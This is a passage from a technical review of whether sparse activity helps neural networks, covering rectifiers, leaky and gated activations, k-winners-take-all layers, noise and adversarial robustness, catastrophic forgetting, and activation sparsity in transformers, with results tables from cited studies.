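Glorot and colleagues also tested how sparsity affects test error. They trained 200 rectifier networks on MNIST from different random starts, using L1 penalties from 0 to 0.01 to vary the share of hidden activations that were zero. Error was about the same for networks with anywhere from 70% to almost 85% zeros, but rose above that range.

So the networks tolerated a lot of sparsity, but there is no sign that it helped them. If zeros were the reason for the rectifier's success, error should have fallen as zeros became more common, but it stayed flat. Networks with far fewer zeros might have done worse, but the range that Glorot and colleagues describe starts at 70% zeros. MNIST is also an easy dataset, and with error already near 1.4%, there was little room for improvement. The rise in error beyond 85% zeros does support their warning about capacity.

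### Does separability come from the zeros?

Glorot and colleagues expected sparse codes to be linearly separable "simply because the information is represented in a high-dimensional space". This argument supports using many units, whether or not they are silent. Cover (1964) had already worked out exactly how much the number of units affects linear separability in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

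Take p patterns of activity across N units and sort them into two classes. There are 2^p ways to do so. Suppose that the patterns are in general position, which means that no N of them are linearly dependent. Then the number of sortings that a linear readout with its threshold fixed at zero can perform is

C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

Orhan (2014) outlines the proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adding one pattern at a time. If a boundary that produces a given sorting of the old patterns can pass through the new pattern, tilting it slightly puts the new pattern on either side, so that sorting becomes two; otherwise it remains one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) of the old sortings become two. Hence C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

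The smallest interesting case is XOR, the problem of telling whether exactly one of two units is on. The two units have four input patterns, which can be sorted into two classes in 16 ways. An adjustable threshold acts like a third unit that is always on, so N = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 possible sortings. The two missing ones are XOR and its opposite. Adding one more dimension raises the count to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so every sorting becomes possible.

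The product of the two inputs can supply that dimension, and it solves the problem equally well as a sparse feature or a dense one. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the product is zero for three of the four patterns. If they are −1 and 1, the product is never zero, and Oregon State University's *Insperable Case and Feature Engineering* shows that the product alone equals the answer.

Two rectifier units can even solve XOR without an extra dimension. With inputs of 0 and 1, let h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Then h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 0 when both are on, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. If the units scale negative values to 18% of their size instead of setting them to zero, the three totals are 0.36, 1 and 0, and the same threshold still works. The solution requires a bend in the activation function. Adding any number of units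 that only compute weighted sums of the inputs would not help.

Exact zeros can lower Cover's count but not raise it. In a layer of 1,000 units with 85% zeros, an average unit outputs zero for 1,700 of 2,000 patterns. Those 1,700 patterns use at most the other 999 units, so any 1,000 of them are linearly dependent. The patterns are therefore not in general position, and Cover's formula gives only an upper limit on the number of possible sortings. The theorem counts all sortings equally, so a sparse code could still make the few useful ones easier to learn.

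Cover also showed why separability alone is a poor guide to generalisation. A linear readout can typically separate about two random patterns per adjustable weight. With 1,000 weights, it can handle nearly every random division of 1,800 patterns into two classes, but almost none of 2,200. When separation is this easy, learning the training patterns does little to determine how new ones are classified. By Cover's formulas, if a readout of 1,000 units has learned 2,000 randomly labelled patterns, about 97% of new patterns could be put in either class by boundaries that fit all the training data. After 3,000 patterns, the figure is still about 50%. Cover's analysis leaves out the clustering found in real categories, which makes generalisation much easier.

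Expansion can't explain why rectifiers beat tanh, because the two kinds of network had the same number of units. On CIFAR-10, the hidden layers were smaller than the input, with 1,000 units for 3,072 pixel values.

Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, separated these factors in a model of the cerebellum's input layer, where about 180 inputs feed about 480 cells. They measured how fast a linear classifier learned random labels from the cells' activity. They shuffled this activity to change the correlations across the population without changing its sparseness or overall variance. The correlations introduced by dense wiring made learning up to 20 times slower, while the decorrelation in sparsely wired networks made it up to four times faster. They concluded that sparse activity contributed less than expansion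 and correlations did.

### Gradients that do not vanish

The main rival explanation for the rectifier's success is that it makes networks easier to train. A network learns by calculating the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the error. This calculation works backward from the output, multiplying by the slope of the activation function at every layer. For tanh, the slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.07 at an input of 2. Three units in a row with inputs of 2 multiply the gradient by about 0.00035, so the lower layers hardly learn. An active rectifier has a slope of 1 however large its input, so the gradient passes through any chain of active units without this shrinkage. Glorot and colleagues gave this as an advantage of the rectifier alongside sparsity.

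They also tried max(0, tanh x), which separates the two explanations because it outputs zero for the same inputs as the rectifier but levels off for large positive ones. They report in a footnote, without figures, that it generalised worse than the units in their main comparison, so zeros were not enough when the positive side levelled off.

Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, compared rectifier and tanh networks on 300 hours of telephone conversations, without pre-training or an L1 penalty. With four hidden layers, the rectifier network got 23.6% of words wrong and the tanh network 25.9%. Rectifier networks also gained more from each added layer, which Maas and colleagues attributed to the absence of vanishing gradients. An average unit in the rectifier network's last hidden layer was active for only 11% of inputs, less than a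 sixth of the tanh figure, and they thought this sparsity might also be part of the explanation. The comparison can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of gradients because rectifiers differ from tanh in both.

### Leaky rectifiers

The same speech experiments introduced the leaky rectifier, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so inactive units still pass back a small gradient. The leaky network got 23.7% of words wrong, almost the same as the standard rectifier network, so exact zeros had little effect on accuracy.

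A slope of 0.01 is so small that the code remains nearly sparse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2015) also tried a much larger leak in *Empirical Evaluation of Rectified Activations in Convolution Network*, keeping the network design and training settings the same for each type of unit. They tested image classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories) and photographs of plankton. Lower values in the table are better. Log-loss measures error and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

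| Slope for negative inputs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Plankton log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard rectifier) | 12.45% | 42.90% | 0.773 |
| 0.01 | 12.66% | 42.05% | 0.760 |
| 0.18 | 11.20% | 40.42% | 0.739 |
| Learned in training | 11.79% | 41.63% | 0.745 |
| Random in training, then fixed | 11.19% | 40.25% | 0.729 |

The rectifier with the larger leak beat the standard rectifier on all three datasets, although almost none of its outputs are zero. Xu and colleagues called their results "negative on the common belief that sparsity is the key" to the rectifier's performance. The results are good evidence that exact zeros are unnecessary, at least on datasets of this size.

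These results are weaker evidence against sparsity in a looser sense. If the inputs to the units are spread evenly around zero, units with negative inputs contribute only about 3% of the summed squared activity at a slope of 0.18, so most of the activity is still in the other units. Better gradients don't fully explain the improvement either. On CIFAR-10, the network with the larger leak made fewer errors on new images than the standard one, even though it made slightly more on its training images (0.36% against 0.32%).

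According to the 2018 review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, when training sets the slope separately for different parts of a network, early layers tend to end up with larger leaks, while the leak in higher layers is almost negligible. Higher layers thus stay close to the standard rectifier even though training could give them a larger leak.

### Silent units learn from less data

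Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) argued in *How far can we go without convolution* that sparsity has a drawback during learning, which they described as data scarcity. When a rectifier outputs zero, its slope is also zero, so that example doesn't change the unit's incoming weights. If a unit is off for 80% of the examples, only the other 20% change its incoming weights. Weights between two sparse layers change even less often, because the units at both ends must be active. With 80% zeros in each layer, one example changes only 4% of the weights between them.

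Convolutional networks largely avoid the problem in their lower layers because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image, and so get thousands of patches from each example. Fully connected networks, like those of Glorot and colleagues, don't get these extra patches. In the networks that Lin and colleagues measured, the share of zeros also grew with depth, so the problem was worst in the higher layers.

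To fix this, they kept the sparse layers but put a smaller, dense layer of linear units between them. On CIFAR-10, two rectifier layers of 4,000 units with 1,000 linear units in between reached 56.84% accuracy, higher than any of the three rectifier-only networks. This arrangement also did better than learned leaks on the same architecture. The improvement was smaller on a physics dataset with 11 million examples, as one would expect if the problem is a shortage of data.

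But the linear layer changes the number of weights as well as the density of the updates. Connecting two layers of 4,000 units directly takes about 16 million weights, while going through 1,000 linear units takes about 8 million. Having fewer weights might also have helped, since there were only 50,000 training images. The experiment is therefore consistent with the data-scarcity argument but doesn't rule out this other explanation.

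### Smooth activations

Later networks often used activation functions that don't output exact zeros for negative inputs. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced a function, GELU, that multiplies each input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU resembles a rectifier with a rounded corner, and its output is −0.16 for an input of −1 and −0.004 for an input of −3. Compared with the rectifier, it lowered test error from 8.16% to 7.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.77% to 20.74% on CIFAR-100. Denser activity did not always help, since the exponential linear unit, whose output approaches −1 for strongly negative inputs, did worse than the rectifier in both tests (8.41% and 22.98%).

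Many large language models now use SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. For each hidden unit, a SwiGLU layer computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function called Swish, and multiplies the two results, a step called gating. Shazeer tested gating and the choice of activation function separately, holding the number of weights and the amount of computation constant. The table gives log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out text.

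| Activation function | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

Without gating, the rectifier was at least as good as the smooth functions. Gating improved all three functions by 0.03 to 0.05, and the gated rectifier, which still outputs exact zeros, came within about 0.01 of the best result. So the spread of SwiGLU is not evidence that zeros are harmful. Gating with no activation function, which has no mechanism for producing zeros, also beat the plain rectifier. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gating and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* described the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

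## Networks forced to keep few units active: noise, attacks and forgetting

In a rectifier network, the share of zeros emerges during training, and an experimenter can only influence it with a penalty. A k-winners-take-all layer fixes that share directly by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. If five units have activations of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 and k is 2, the layer outputs 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0 and 0. The cutoff depends on the input, so a faint image and a bright one activate the same number of units.

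Like silent rectifiers, losing units learn nothing from the current example, so a unit that never wins never learns, and a few early winners can end up representing everything. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, counter this with "boosting". Before picking the winners, they multiply each activation by e^(β(t − d)), where t is the share of inputs for which a unit should win (k divided by the number of units) and d is the share for which it has recently won. With t = 10% and β = 1.5, this multiplies the activation of a unit that never wins by 1.16 and that of a unit that always wins by 0.26. They use the boosted values only to pick the winners, which then pass on their original activations. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, instead start with every unit active and gradually lower k, so that all units learn something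 before the competition begins.

### Random noise

Ahmad and Scheinkman's case for sparse codes starts from the chance of a false match. Suppose a unit looks for a pattern of s active inputs out of n, and responds if at least θ of them are on. A random pattern with a active inputs sets it off by accident with probability

P = Σ (s choose b)(n − s choose a − b) / (n choose a), summed over b from θ to s

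In their example s is 24 and θ is 12, so the unit still responds when half of its pattern is missing. A random pattern with 500 of 1,000 inputs on triggers the unit about 58% of the time. With only 24 on, the chance is about 3 in 10^15. Doubling the number of inputs to 2,000, still with 24 on, makes a false match about 4,000 times less likely. A unit reading a large sparse layer can therefore respond to badly damaged versions of its pattern while rarely responding to random ones.

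The calculation assumes that the other patterns are random and evenly spread, but real inputs resemble one another. A noisy handwritten 4, for example, is more likely to be mistaken for a 9 than for a random pattern. Ahmad and Scheinkman acknowledge that errors rise as patterns become less evenly spread. With graded activations, errors also rise when the inputs are large compared with the weights, because one shared unit can then be enough to cross the threshold.

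They tested the idea on MNIST digits, setting between 0 and 50% of the pixels in each test image to near white, in steps of 5%. Their networks had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer. Because the argument is about combining sparse activity with sparse weights, their main sparse network had both, with 30% of the possible connections into the fully connected layer. The table gives accuracy without noise and the average over all 11 noise levels, each averaged over ten runs.

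| Convolutional layers | Fully connected layer | Weights into that layer | No noise | All noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | Rectifier | Dense | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Rectifier | k-winners | Sparse | 99.1% | 91.2% |
| k-winners | Rectifier | Dense | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| k-winners | k-winners | Dense | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| k-winners | Rectifier | Sparse | 98.9% | 64.2% |
| k-winners | k-winners | Sparse | 99.1% | 94.3% |

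Sparse activity can apparently help without sparse weights: using k-winners in the convolutional layers alone beat the all-rectifier network by almost five points. In the fully connected layer, neither kind of sparsity helped by itself. Given sparse convolutional layers, adding only k-winners there lowered the noise score by 1.8 points, and adding only sparse weights lowered it by 29. Adding both raised it by 1.3. (The size of the 29-point drop is hard to interpret, because the paper gives the share of non-zero weights in that network as 0.3% in one place and 30% in another.)

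The sparse convolutional layers were also larger, with 32 and 64 filters rather than 30 and 30, so size may account for some of the five points. Ordinary design choices also affect the noise score. An all-rectifier network with one convolutional layer scored only 67.8%, and adding a second layer raised the score by 20 points without changing the activation rule.

The comparison on spoken digits is better matched, because the dense and sparse networks had the same number of filters and hidden units. Their accuracy on clean recordings was almost the same (96.4% and 96.7%), but across all levels of added white noise the sparse network got 29% more answers right. However, the sparse network also had 40% of the possible connections into its hidden layer, so this result supports combining sparse connections with sparse activity, not sparse activity alone.

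### Deliberate attacks

Random noise is a milder test than an adversarial example, which is an input with a small change chosen to make the network give the wrong answer. Random changes to the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image mostly cancel in a unit's weighted sum. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up, which makes the total effect about 55 times as large if the weights are equal in size. Attackers usually find these directions by following the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels.

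Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to make that gradient useless in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. When two units are almost tied for the last winning place, a tiny change to the input can switch which one wins. The network's output can then jump, because the two units may have very different outgoing weights. This defence relies on the active set being unstable, whereas Glorot and colleagues had hoped that sparse codes would keep roughly the same units active under small changes. Xiao and colleagues say that training still works because a small change in the weights alters the winners for only a few training examples at a time.

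They replaced the rectifiers in a standard 18-layer convolutional network with k-winners layers that kept 10% of units active. On CIFAR-10, the rectifier network classified 92.9% of clean images correctly and none under the most damaging of several attacks. The k-winners network scored 89.3% on clean images and 13.1% under the most damaging attack. With adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples, accuracy under attack was 43.6% for rectifiers and 50.7% for k-winners, while accuracy on clean images was 83.5% for rectifiers and 78.9% for k-winners. Keeping fewer than about 10% of units active sharply reduced accuracy both on clean images and under attack.

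The improvement disappeared on retesting. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for each of 13 published defences and defeated them all. Accuracy for the k-winners defence fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. The second result is worse for k-winners, because adversarial training had given the rectifier network real protection and using k-winners removed it. Adversarial training depends on finding good adversarial examples to learn from, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that a network trained against a weak attack won't resist a stronger one.

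So the adversarial examples already existed, and the jumps only made them harder to find with the usual method. This removes what had looked like strong evidence that a sparse code is robust in general. It doesn't contradict the results on random noise, because Ahmad and Scheinkman did not choose their noise to exploit the network.

### Forgetting when tasks come in sequence

The argument about forgetting is older, and its mechanism is clearer. A network that learns one task and then a second often loses the first almost completely, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) attributes this to overlap between hidden representations. It measures the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging over units. For example, the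 patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

Overlap matters because the standard learning algorithm changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit sending signals through it, so connections from silent units don't change. If every item activates a random 10% of the hidden units, about 35% of the units that an old item relies on stay silent through the next ten new items. With 1% of units active per item, the figure is 90%, and with 50% it is 0.1%.

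French's remedy, called activation sharpening, is a gentle form of k-winners-take-all. At each training step, the k most active hidden units move a fifth of the way toward 1 and the others a fifth of the way toward 0, and the network adjusts its incoming weights to match. French taught a network with eight hidden units 11 associations, then a new one, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the originals. The averages over 20 runs were:

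| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

This is close to a controlled test of the coding level, and performance was best at an intermediate level, as predicted. French suggested using the smallest number of active units, k, that provides more patterns than there are items to learn. Eight units give 8 patterns with one active and 28 with two, so the rule gives k = 2 for 11 associations, which was also the best value in the results. However, the network was tiny, and the new "task" was a single item.

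A larger test gave the opposite result. French (1994), in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, trained a network with ten hidden units to tell the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. The network then learned ten invented members who voted with one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. Networks with very sparse codes took longer to relearn the original members than standard networks did. Average overlap was low only because most units were silent for every member. The few active units were much the same for Democrats and Republicans, so changing those units' weights disturbed both, and few other active units could compensate.

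French then tried a method that pushes the hidden patterns of successive items apart when their correct answers differ, without requiring most units to be silent. It cut relearning time by more than half compared with standard training. French concluded that separation between the patterns protects old learning, and that sparsity helps only when it produces that separation. In this report's terms, the failed codes had population sparseness without lifetime sparseness.

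### Sparse distributed memory

Bricken and colleagues ran into the same problem on a larger scale and found ways to prevent it. Their network is based on Pentti Kanerva's 1988 model, sparse distributed memory. The model stores each item only in the units whose "addresses" are closest to it, and answers a query by reading from the units closest to the query. In the network version, k-winners-take-all picks the closest units in a single hidden layer. All input vectors and incoming weight vectors are scaled to the same length, and units have no adjustable baseline, so a unit can win only by matching the input well.

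To test forgetting, they split CIFAR-10 into five pairs of categories and trained the network on one pair after another, with 2,000 passes through each. The network then had to choose among all ten categories, with no indication of which pair an image came from. A network that remembers only the last pair scores about 20%. Before this training, a fixed, pre-trained network had converted the images into lists of 256 numbers, and the hidden layer had been trained on a large set of other photographs. All the networks in the table have 1,000 hidden units except the rectifier network, which has 10,000.

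| Network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rectifier | 21% |
| k-winners alone, k = 10 | 29% |
| Sparse distributed memory, k = 10 | 63% |
| Sparse distributed memory, k = 1 | 70% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 67% |
| Sparse distributed memory (k = 10) with elastic weight consolidation | 83% |
| Trained on all ten categories at once | 93% |

Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Unlike the sparse network, it needs a signal when one task ends and the next begins.

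Keeping 99% of the units silent was far from enough by itself. Without the other constraints, the same small group of units with large weights was active for every task, and each new task overwrote those weights. Removing the equal-length rule from the full network, or allowing adjustable baselines, brought accuracy back down to 20%. French had seen this failure in the voting records, where the few active units were always the same ones.

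Sparse activity seems to protect old weights only if training leaves the weights of silent units unchanged. Many training algorithms use momentum, meaning that they adjust weights according to a running average of earlier gradients. They can therefore change a silent unit's weights, and can make oversized changes when the unit becomes active again. Accuracy fell from 63% to 54% with simple momentum and to 23% with Adam, a popular algorithm that also rescales each change.

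Bricken and colleagues also subtract the strongest loser's activation from each winner's before passing it on. In the five-unit example above, the outputs become 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.7. Leaving the winners unchanged reduced final accuracy from 63% to 38%, although it gave better results during pre-training. They think subtraction helps by slowing learning wherever many units match an input about equally well. Subtraction also removes the jumps that the adversarial defence relied on, because a unit about to lose its place already has an output close to zero.

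All the ablations kept k-winners, the rule that leaves only the k most active units on, so the clearest evidence about sparsity itself comes from changing k. As k fell, final accuracy rose, but performance on the pre-training task mostly declined. With 10,000 hidden units, sparse distributed memory reached 71%, while a model based on the fruit fly's smell-learning circuit, which also keeps only the most active units, reached 82%.

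### The cost in transfer

Less overlap should mean less transfer, and French argued in 1991 that a network "can't have it both ways". Lewandowsky and colleagues disputed this, reporting that sharpening left generalisation essentially intact. French replied that they had measured the overall level of output activity rather than its pattern, and gave a small counterexample. In it, a network with three hidden units and five outputs learns three items, each with its own hidden unit. Two outputs should be off for all three items, and they stay off for any new input. A standard network would respond to new inputs in more varied ways, and so could distinguish more of them.

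Evidence from larger networks is mixed, partly because final accuracy after a series of tasks depends on both how well a network learned each task and how much it remembers. When Bricken and colleagues omitted pre-training on other photographs, accuracy with 1,000 units and k = 1 fell from 70% to 56%, so this very sparse network did use its earlier learning. With 10,000 units and k = 10, omitting pre-training raised accuracy from 71% to 77%.

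Keeping too few units active can reduce accuracy on a single task. A convolutional network trained jointly with a sparse final layer on all of CIFAR-10 matched a rectifier network as long as k, the number of active units, was at least 250, whether the layer had 1,000 units or 10,000. The number of active units seemed to matter more than the fraction. On a small-image version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few to match the rectifier network.

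### Changing only the number of active units

Some studies, such as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025), impose sparsity on a network that has already been trained and measure how much sparsity the network tolerates. To test whether sparsity helps learning, a study has to vary the limit on active units during training.

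Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, varied the limit on active units while training a single network, on the idea that a representation that works with both many and few active units should generalise better. Training on CIFAR-10 began with no limit, and the share of activations each layer could keep then shrank slightly after every pass through the data. When training accuracy dropped too far, the limit returned to 100% and the cycle began again. The best test accuracy was 86.9% with ordinary training, 87.97% when the share shrank by one percentage point per pass, and 88.02% when it shrank by 2% of its current value per pass.

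An improvement of 1.1 percentage points is 110 of the 10,000 test images. Each figure comes from one run, so it is unclear how much of the difference is chance. Wang also chose the best of up to 500 passes by performance on the test images, which favours whichever method fluctuates more. There was no network with a fixed, low limit for comparison. The best results came after the limit had returned to a fairly high level, so if the effect is real, it may come from alternating the limit. As Wang acknowledges, making the network sparser did not in itself improve generalisation.

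*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on a different task. It used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct their input from a wide hidden layer with only k active units. The experiment tested every combination of three values of k (32, 64 and 128) and three layer widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 units), with three runs of each and the same amount of training data. Among other outcomes, it used paraphrased text to measure how reliably rarely used features responded. This reliability fell by an average of 14.8 percentage points as k rose from 32 to 128, but differed by only about 1.9 points between widths. The drop is probably because a larger k admits weaker activations, which a slight rewording can push below the cutoff. The share of cases near the cutoff rose from 10% to 54%. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with error at the largest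 width falling from 1.35 to 0.89, so the best k depends on whether accuracy or reliability matters more.

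## Sparse activity in transformers and mixture-of-experts models

Networks often learn to keep few units active even when engineers don't force them to. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, develop very sparse activity in ordinary training if they use rectifiers.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer has two parts. An attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. With rectifiers, the block computes

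f(x) = Σ max(0, kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the token's list of numbers, and hidden unit i has incoming weights kᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ. If x matches kᵢ well enough to give a positive result, the unit adds a multiple of vᵢ to the output; otherwise it adds nothing. Studies of activation sparsity in transformers usually count the non-zero values among these hidden units, for each token and each layer. The lists passed between layers are generally dense.

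### How sparse trained transformers become

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted active units in T5-Base, a language model, and ViT-B/16, an image classifier that treats patches of a picture as tokens. Both have 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward block. With random starting weights, about half are active. After training, an average of 2.7% were active in T5-Base (about 83 units), with layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%, and an average of 6.3% were active in ViT-B/16 (about 194 units). ViT-B/16 normally uses the smooth GELU function, and replacing it with a rectifier lowered accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

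Average activity can be low even when the same few units respond to every input, which makes the code useless, as in French's voting network. Li and colleagues checked for this by tracking every unit in the first block of T5-Base over about 410,000 tokens. A few units were active for around half of the tokens, but 93.5% of all units were active for less than a tenth, and every unit was active at least once. The code therefore had lifetime sparseness as well as population sparseness.

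Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer version of T5, many middle layers had less than 1% of their units active, while no layer in the shallower versions was that sparse. Widening the blocks lowered the percentage of active units but raised the number active for each token.

### Sparsity without anything to learn

Li and colleagues found that the image model's activity was sparse even when they trained it on data without the regularities found in photographs and sentences. They tested this because a network that finds such regularities could describe each input with a few well-chosen units. When they gave every image a random label, in every layer fewer than 10% of units were active. The same was true when they kept the labels but replaced each image with random pixels.

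In a third experiment, both the pixels and the labels were random, and the network never saw the same pair twice. Some of the middle layers became denser than usual, with 10% to 20% of units active, still far below the initial 50%.

Because sparsity also arises on random data, structure in the data cannot be its only cause. In the third experiment, most units became inactive even though the model had no pattern to generalise from and no repeated examples to memorise. Sparsity can therefore arise without successful learning, so when a good model is sparse, the sparsity need not have contributed to its performance.

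### Explanations from training

Li and colleagues suggest that the training process itself pushes activity down, and they prove this for the start of training. Suppose the network's error is half the squared distance between its output f(x) and a target y. For an active unit i in the last block, the slope of the error with respect to the unit's activation aᵢ is

(f(x) − y) · vᵢ

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random, average zero, and are unrelated to one another and to the target. Averaged over starting weights, every term in this product is zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive. Reducing the activation therefore reduces the error on average, because it removes some of the noise that a unit with random outgoing weights adds to the output. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification.

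The proof covers only the last block and the first training step. After that step, the outgoing weights depend on the targets, so the terms no longer cancel. In T5-Base, however, the share of active units kept falling for some time before levelling off.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* that other explanations also have restrictions. Some apply only to two-layer networks, while others need added noise or a special training method. Their own explanation is meant for deep networks with ordinary training and is based on flat minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change reduces the error, and it is flat if small changes barely increase the error. Many researchers think that the randomness of ordinary training moves networks toward flat minima, and that networks at flat minima generalise better.

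The link to sparsity comes from the gradient. Let gⱼ be the slope of the error with respect to the activation of unit j. For a single token x, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is gⱼx if the unit is active and zero if it is silent. Squaring these gradients, adding them up over all units and averaging over the training data gives

average number of active units = (average total squared gradient) / (average of ‖x‖²gⱼ² over active units)

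Peng and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, the numerator equals a measure of curvature called "augmented flatness". Despite the name, lower values mean a flatter minimum, so if the denominator stays the same, a flatter minimum means fewer active units. When a network processes several tokens together, the measure applies to a hypothetical version of the network in which each token has its own copy of the weights.

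This equation is an identity, true of a rectifier network with half its units active as well as one with 3%, so it cannot establish what causes sparsity. For that we need to know how its two parts change during training. In image models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, the numerator, which measures curvature, rose during training, especially at the beginning. Activity became sparser because the denominator, the average contribution of an active unit, rose faster. If the numerator doubles while the denominator quadruples, for example, the number of active units halves. So the networks did not become sparse by becoming flatter on this measure, as the simplest version of the explanation would suggest. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet explains why the two quantities change as they do.

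A silent rectifier has both zero output and zero slope. To test which of these training favours, Peng and colleagues ran a second experiment in the same paper, using image models with activation functions whose flat section lies at 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70% of units ended up on the flat section, where they were unresponsive but had non-zero outputs. The experiment used only CIFAR-10, and the functions had steep edges designed to strengthen the effect. Even so, the result suggests that training favours unresponsive units, and that sparse activity in rectifier networks is a by-product of this, because a rectifier is flat where its output is zero.

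Peng and colleagues also used their equation to make transformers sparser. They kept the inputs to each block large, added separate adjustable baselines for each token position, and replaced the rectifier with a function whose slope increases with its input. The table gives the share of active units and the results on test data, where higher accuracy and lower loss are better.

| Model and training data | Active units, standard | Active units, modified | Result, standard | Result, modified |
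|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1K | 8.7% | 5.5% | 77.35% accuracy | 76.77% accuracy |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet-1K | 5.7% | 4.1% | 79.75% accuracy | 79.82% accuracy |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54.81% accuracy | 54.60% accuracy |
| ViT-Base, captioned images | 9.2% | 7.5% | 0.984 loss | 1.067 loss |
| T5-Base, web text | 29.9% | 18.0% | 4.88 loss | 4.78 loss |

The sparser model did slightly worse in three cases and slightly better in two, with one training run for each. For T5-Base, Peng and colleagues credit the improvement to the extra baselines and the new activation function, not to sparsity. The standard T5-Base in this study also had about ten times as many active units as the one in the earlier study, although both had the same design and were trained on the same type of text. The degree of sparsity must therefore depend heavily on the details of training.

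### Limiting the number of active units

To test whether sparsity is useful, Li and colleagues added a k-winners-take-all step, which they call top-k, to each feed-forward block. They trained image models on ImageNet-1K with and without a limit of 128 active units out of 3,072, leaving all other settings unchanged.

| Test | Standard | At most 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
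| Accuracy, 40% of training labels random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy, 80% of training labels random | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy, Gaussian noise in test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy, impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy, shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers but only 80% of them are right, the gap for that set is 10 points.

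This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in machine learning. The limit made no difference on clean images but improved every other result. The improvement on noisy images fits Ahmad and Scheinkman's results, though both studies tested random noise, not noise chosen by an attacker.

However, both models were sparse, so we can't use this comparison to judge how a dense code would have performed. The limit of 128 units is 4.2% of the block, and the standard image model already used about 6% on average. The limit must therefore have acted mainly on the tokens and layers that would otherwise have used many units.

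The results for random labels may also reflect a general benefit of preventing memorisation, rather than one specific to sparsity. With 80% of the labels random, the standard model's accuracy on new images began to fall after about 45,000 training steps, while its accuracy on the training images kept rising because it was memorising wrong labels. The limit on active units prevented this, but stopping the training earlier would have prevented some of it too.

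On larger tasks, the limit slightly reduced accuracy. A version of T5 with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) lost about 0.3% when limited to 128 active units. The image model lost about the same when limited to 256 active units on a dataset with 21,000 categories. Transformers can thus learn almost as well under a strict limit, but these results don't suggest that they learn ordinary tasks better.

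### Models whose activations are never exactly zero

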